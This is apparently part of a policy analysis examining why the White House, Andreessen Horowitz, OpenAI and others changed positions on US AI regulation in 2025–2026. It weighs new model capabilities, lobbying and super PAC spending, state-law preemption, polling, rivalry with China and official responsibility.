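If evidence changes people's minds, it should do so regardless of their jobs or investments, and mainly about the danger it concerns. The White House's response to Mythos fits this well. Within a month of Anthropic's announcement, officials who had wanted fewer rules were discussing government approval of new models, and the order President Trump signed in June covered only models with strong cyber abilities. David Sacks also accepted the cyber risk, but in July Leicht and Phillips-Robins still counted him and Marc Andreessen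 among those who dismiss most other AI dangers as hypotheticals raised by "doomers".

The Mythos announcement can't explain the earlier changes. The White House endorsed testing for weapons risks more than eight months before it, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) suggested a federal testing office almost four months before it.

Less famous evidence existed by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. On July 17, six days before the AI Action Plan came out, OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risks with its ChatGPT agent. The federal testing program began before both events, and the White House cited neither in the plan, but they may have made the program easier to keep.

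James Pethokoukis and Lyons of AEI were among the writers who still opposed government approval after Mythos, though Lyons accepted that the risks were clear. So the evidence seems to have changed people's minds about whether a danger was real more than about what to do. Someone can consistently believe that a model could break into a bank and that officials would handle the problem badly.

### Commercial interest

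Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is putting about 40 percent of its new capital in 2026 into AI and has invested in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm. An investor with that stake has reason to accept duties that cost start-ups little and resist expensive ones. a16z did roughly that when it suggested federal tests and a short list of disclosures but opposed audits and safety plans. This stake does much less to explain when the firm's position changed, because a16z was already a large AI investor in 2023, when it wanted no new duties for developers.

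The firm's lobbying grew quickly over the same period. It spent $950,000 in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The Revolving Door Project gives a total of $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025, which implies that in 2025 the firm spent about:

$6.24 million − $0.95 million − $1.7 million ≈ $3.6 million

The totals roughly doubled each year, though they include spending on cryptocurrency and other subjects. According to figures reported by The American Bazaar, by August 2025 a16z had spent about twelve times as much that year as Sequoia Capital, another large venture firm.

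Companies that wanted stronger rules also increased their lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier. In the second quarter it spent nearly $2 million on subjects that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Quartz (2026) put OpenAI's spending that quarter at $1.2 million. Across all clients, Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These sums show how much companies cared about AI policy but not which policies they wanted.

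Campaign donations are easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of candidates), launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that the super PAC had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026. More than 99 percent of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The super PAC and its affiliated groups announced that they had raised over $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

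Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave that network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from donors on both sides and describes their purpose as buying political influence. That may be fair, but the two sides wanted opposite laws.

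OpenAI is the hardest case for this explanation, because the positions of the company and its president, Greg Brockman, diverged. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, that Leading the Future did not speak for it, and that it supported "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems". Within days it proposed mandatory federal evaluations. According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman had told staff by the end of September that he did not plan to give the super PAC a second $25 million and that it had become "so much of a distraction".

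Others explained the split differently. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, said pressure from his network's super PACs had made OpenAI keep its distance, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited OpenAI's own staff. The messages are the best of this evidence because people wrote them to colleagues at the time. A company that gives way to its researchers may also be protecting its business, but a commercial explanation that includes keeping employees happy could fit almost any decision, so it can't be tested.

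Academic work has so far dealt more with how companies exert influence than with why positions change. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. Because the study relies on what the experts believe companies do, it can't show whether a particular company adopted or dropped a position for money.

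### Pressure from state laws

People who want Congress to override state laws have a reason to offer federal duties in exchange, and that reason gets stronger as states pass more laws. The House bills of June and July 2026 are the clearest case because their sponsors wrote the exchange into the text.

The evidence on a16z is less direct but still fairly strong. The Revolving Door Project reports that the firm paid one California lobbying company about $130,000 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose SB 1047, and $360,000 since 2025 for work on a longer list of bills that included SB 53. In November 2025 Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The firm published its roadmap for Congress in December, eleven weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and within days of Trump's order against state AI laws.

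New evidence alone would not lead a firm to accept federal testing while opposing state duties on developers. The need for classified knowledge can justify leaving weapons-related tests to federal agencies. But a state doesn't need classified knowledge to make a company publish a safety plan, and a16z opposed that requirement too.

Groups that a16z funds did not always agree about state laws. An affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future supported Illinois's SB 315, while the American Innovators Network, which a16z also backs, criticized it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suggested the firm was trying to hedge its bets. He may be right, but Leading the Future had other large donors, who may have wanted something different from a16z.

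The push to preempt state laws does not explain the weapons tests in the AI Action Plan, which did not offer them in return for preemption. The tests could look like a concession because the White House published the plan three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, but Trump had set the July 22 deadline in January, when he gave officials 180 days to write a plan. State laws also explain little about the June 2026 order on voluntary review, which did not affect them. Nor do they explain why OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, since a company trying to escape state rules would be unlikely to ask for new ones.

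### Public opinion and the midterms

If voters caused the changes, elected officials should have changed their positions first, after public opinion shifted and on the subjects voters cared about. This explanation doesn't fit the best series of polls, in which the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether they are more excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

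| Pew survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then stayed roughly level. The later fall of two points is about what chance could produce with samples of this size. The White House and a16z came to support testing in 2025, two years after the jump. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into their budget bill the same month Gallup finished its interviews.

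By 2026, AI data centers had become a new grievance. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed one in their area, mostly because of the environment and quality of life. In a September CNN poll, more than 75 percent had fears or concerns about AI's growth (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Pew's question was worded differently, so the gap between its 50 percent and CNN's 75 percent doesn't measure a trend. None of these questions was about pathogens or cyberattacks, the subjects on which officials changed policy.

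Newsweek also rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the overall results did not divide neatly by party. A single set of ratings can't show who changed position. A better test would be to rate the same people's statements from 2023 onward on the same scale.

The elections themselves came too late to cause most of the changes. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First spent between $12 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act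 and supported a moratorium on data centers. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote afterward that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

The networks then spent much less. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the critics he interviewed thought the industry had discovered how unpopular it was. Another possible reason is that Leading the Future copied the methods of cryptocurrency groups, which White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes as deliberately giving to likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their record. Both motives may have mattered, but we can't tell from the spending how much each did.

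On November 3 the AI industry lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two pro-industry groups had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The same night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). But Republicans supported by Public First lost too. In Florida's 25th District, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so party probably mattered more than AI policy in such races. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had also found that candidates were not clearly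 winning or losing on AI alone.

Fear of the coming election may have influenced Congress in September, but it is a poor explanation for what the White House and a16z did in 2025.

### DeepSeek and the race with China

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

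At first DeepSeek's R1 made light-touch advocates more opposed to rules. Vice President Vance gave his Paris speech three weeks after its release. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed how narrow America's lead was, and asked for relief from state AI laws. In August Casado and colleagues listed China's rapid progress among the reasons American policymakers had lost interest in a pause. This is a stated cause, but the change it explains is the opposite of the move toward testing.

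R1 doesn't fully explain even that change. Andreessen had been using the argument about China since June 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 came out.

Rivalry with China explains more about the form testing took. The White House defended the tests partly as a way to anticipate adversaries, and most of the evaluations CAISI has published are of Chinese models. But fear of China doesn't explain why a16z suggested testing whether American models can evade human control.

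In May 2026, Pete Hegseth cited China as a reason for tighter limits on models like Mythos, and Trump cited it as a reason to cancel the signing of the review order. Since the argument can support either more control or less, it is a poor predictor of how anyone's position will change.

### The responsibilities of office

An official who would be blamed for a cyberattack on the banks has a stronger reason to act than an investor with the same opinions. Officials should therefore move further than allies outside government, and in spring 2026 they did. Bessent and Wiles worked to save the voluntary review, while Sacks, who was no longer in his White House post, helped stop the May draft. Andreessen advises the president through the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but its members would not be held responsible for a failed bank or hospital.

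The comparison is flawed because Sacks left office shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, so he never had to deal with it there. He might have opposed the order even if he had stayed. While in government, he helped produce the AI Action Plan but also backed the moratorium.

Holding office did not by itself change people quickly either. Trump's officials had been responsible for national security for more than a year before any of them proposed pre-release reviews of models. That responsibility probably made them react more strongly to Mythos, but without Mythos they might have done very little. Ball's case is also evidence against this explanation, because his view had shifted before he entered the White House.

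Officials were not independent of investors, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. According to the Revolving Door Project, a former White House official told Bloomberg that Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist, could veto any AI proposal. If so, the firm and the administration should have changed their views together, but the White House endorsed weapons testing five months before a16z did.

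### Several causes at once

The Cato Institute's change fits none of the six explanations well. Juan Londoño, like Ball, wanted a law to restrain officials after their treatment of Anthropic, and neither man had to become more afraid of AI to want one.

Most of the other changes had more than one likely cause. The ratings below reflect how well the dates, the content of each change and people's own statements agree.

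| Change | Likely causes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves from licensing (May 2023) to rules that do not slow it down (May 2025) | Commercial interest; rivalry with China | Moderate for commercial interest. Weaker for China, because the company opposed SB 1047 before R1 |
| White House endorses CBRN and cyber testing (July 2025) | An inherited program; rivalry with China; perhaps early evidence on biology | Strong for the inherited program. Moderate for China, which the plan cites. Weak for new evidence |
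| a16z suggests federal testing and some disclosure (December 2025) | State laws; commercial interest | Moderate. The dates and the choice of duties fit, but the firm has not said that state laws changed its mind |
| White House adopts voluntary review (June 2026) | Mythos; the responsibilities of office | Strong for Mythos. Moderate for office |
| House sponsors combine preemption with safety duties (June and July 2026) | State laws; perhaps Mythos | Strong for state laws, because the exchange is in the bills. Weak for Mythos |
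| OpenAI asks for mandatory testing and national rules (June to September 2026) | New capabilities; employee pressure; state laws | Moderate. The company cites capabilities, but the other causes overlap in time |
| Cato's Londoño asks for a narrow statute (July 2026) | The government's treatment of Anthropic | Strong. He gives this reason, and the dates fit |
| Senator Cruz joins talks on catastrophic risk (September 2026) | The wish for preemption; new capabilities; the coming election | Weak. All three were present, and he has not said which mattered |
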